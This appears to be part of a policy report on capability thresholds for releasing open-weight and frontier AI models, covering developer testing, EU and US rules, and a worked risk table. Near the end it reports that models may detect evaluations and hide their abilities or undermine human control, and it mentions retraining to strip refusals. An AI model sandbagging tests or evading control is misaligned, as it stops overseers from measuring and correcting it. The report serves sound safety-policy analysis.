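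The retraining also shows only what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model with 2025 methods. Someone with better training data or newer methods might get more, and the weights will still be available to them. A developer should therefore leave a wider margin below the threshold for open weights than for a closed model, which it can retest and withdraw if necessary.

Small increases, like the possible one in biology, can also add up over many releases. A fixed limit on what any open-weight model may do after retraining would prevent this, but one developer can't impose it on the others.

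### Inkling and the state of the world's defences

When Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026, it proposed that a developer should ask both whether a model is safe and whether the surrounding "ecosystem" is ready for it (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). The ecosystem includes the organisations that have to repair their software or catch an attack in progress, and the researchers who build defensive tools.

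The company tested what Inkling knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could use that knowledge. It also tested how the model responded to harmful requests, including requests in 17 languages that used text, images and sound. Four outside organisations tested the model before release: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. To look for worst-case abilities, the company also retrained the models, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

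In the internal tests, the Inkling models did about as well as other open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab considered whether Inkling might still make harmful abilities easier to use, because it handles images and sound and is easy to customise. The lab concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

That conclusion is very weak evidence about whether the world was ready. It relies on similar models already being public, so the developer of a much stronger open-weight model could not use the same argument. The company acknowledges that it has not worked out every step, and it does not specify how much readiness would be enough.

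A numerical threshold for release is possible in computer security. A developer could give its model to defenders, count the serious flaws they find in important software, and publish the weights only after the owners of, say, 95 per cent of the affected systems have installed the fixes. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was far too short to meet such a condition.

Considering readiness allows a decision to change while the model stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab would move in stages, from monitored access to wider release, and at each stage "choose the most open option the evidence supports". A model too dangerous to publish in January might be acceptable in December if defenders have used the time to prepare, whereas a threshold based on capability alone would lead to the same decision in both months.

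### Government thresholds

The American executive order of 2 June 2026 applies to any "covered frontier model". The standard for what counts as one is secret, so outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. The order's voluntary scheme also does little about open weights. An American developer could show the government an open-weight model before publishing it, but a Chinese developer has little reason to do so, and a review before release can't recall weights that are already public.

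The European Union's AI Act first filters general-purpose models by the computing power used to train them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. Companies that sign the code of practice, which helps them show that they comply, must then set thresholds based mainly on capability. In the text that METR quotes, these thresholds must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached. This order makes sense because counting calculations takes far fewer resources than testing capabilities.

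The Act covers open-weight models. It exempts freely licensed open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, and it applies to foreign developers who offer their models in Europe. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them. The Act is harder to apply to people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Someone who cheaply retrains a downloaded model to stop it refusing dangerous requests uses far less than that.

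California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law has no general exception for open-weight models, but a small company could publish a powerful model without having to write a framework.

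SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds. It turns voluntary promises into legal duties, which makes them more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its broader policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with the law.

The rules have nevertheless changed what companies assess. In 2025, OpenAI decided to handle the risk of AI persuasion outside its main framework (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. This document includes risk levels for harmful manipulation, a risk that the European code requires its signatories to assess.

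### When the tests stop working

A test can rule out a danger only while models still fail it. Once Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the test could no longer measure the model's full ability or any improvement in the next model. AISI had the same problem when its longest hacking tasks became too easy.

Harder tests can help, but some thresholds are difficult to test. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. In its example, larger computers and better methods together make training nine times as effective in a normal year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times as effective. To know that AI had caused the speedup, the company would have to estimate how fast its researchers would have progressed without it.

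In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers for a strong argument that the model is safe. Such an argument can include more evidence than a test score, but it can also make it easier for a company to persuade itself that its model is safe.

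A capable model might also notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind also has a tracked level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control, but a model at that level might be able to hide this during the test. Retraining may help, as in the gpt-oss study, because it rewards the model for showing its full ability, but it is less useful for predicting how a model will behave when it thinks nobody is watching.

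Developers also judge their own models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the framework, welcomes the lower tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The company's explanation, that the new wording better matched the threat, was reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a change that merely suits the company.

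Developers are sometimes strict when they assess their own systems. OpenAI accepted extra costs and interrupted its work when it decided that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately determine which developers have to justify their systems' safety and whether their arguments are adequate. Outside testers already do part of this work, as they did for Inkling, but they usually depend on the developer for access and time.

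### One capability score, different decisions

Even a perfect test of capability would not settle who should have the model. In an invented example, testers find that a model raises a criminal's chance of completing a certain serious attack from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Each year 200 people attempt this attack, and the government allows a release only if it adds no more than one successful attack a year.

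The model raises the chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent for each attacker it helps, which adds 0.04 expected successes per attacker. The total increase depends on how many attackers it helps.

| Form of release | Attackers helped | Successful attacks added per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service that stops 95 per cent of attackers | 10 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Monitored service that stops 36 per cent | 128 | 5.1 | No |
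| Open weights that three quarters of attackers manage to use | 150 | 6 | No |
| The same, but 140 of them already have an equally good open model | 10 | 0.4 | Yes |

The model has the same capability score in every row, but it passes as a well-monitored service and fails as open weights unless a similar open model is already available. The service that stops 36 per cent blocks about as much as GLM-5.3's safeguards did at their best in Anthropic's tests, and it adds nearly as much harm as open weights.

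Fixing enough flaws could bring an open-weight release within the limit. If defenders' repairs cut the success rate with the model to 1.5 per cent, while the rate without it stayed at 1 per cent, 150 attackers with the model would add 0.75 successes a year. But if people later trained the published model further and raised the success rate with it to 3 per cent, the same attackers would add 3 successes a year, and the developer could not withdraw the model.

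The result also depends heavily on the number of attackers. With 20 attackers instead of 200, every release in the table would be acceptable, and with 2,000 none would be. Nobody knows the actual number, which is the main reason developers avoid thresholds based directly on risk.

They could still take access into account by setting two capability thresholds, one for monitored services and a lower one for open weights. This would only require evidence that more attackers can use published weights than can get past the service's safeguards, not an estimate of how many attackers there are.
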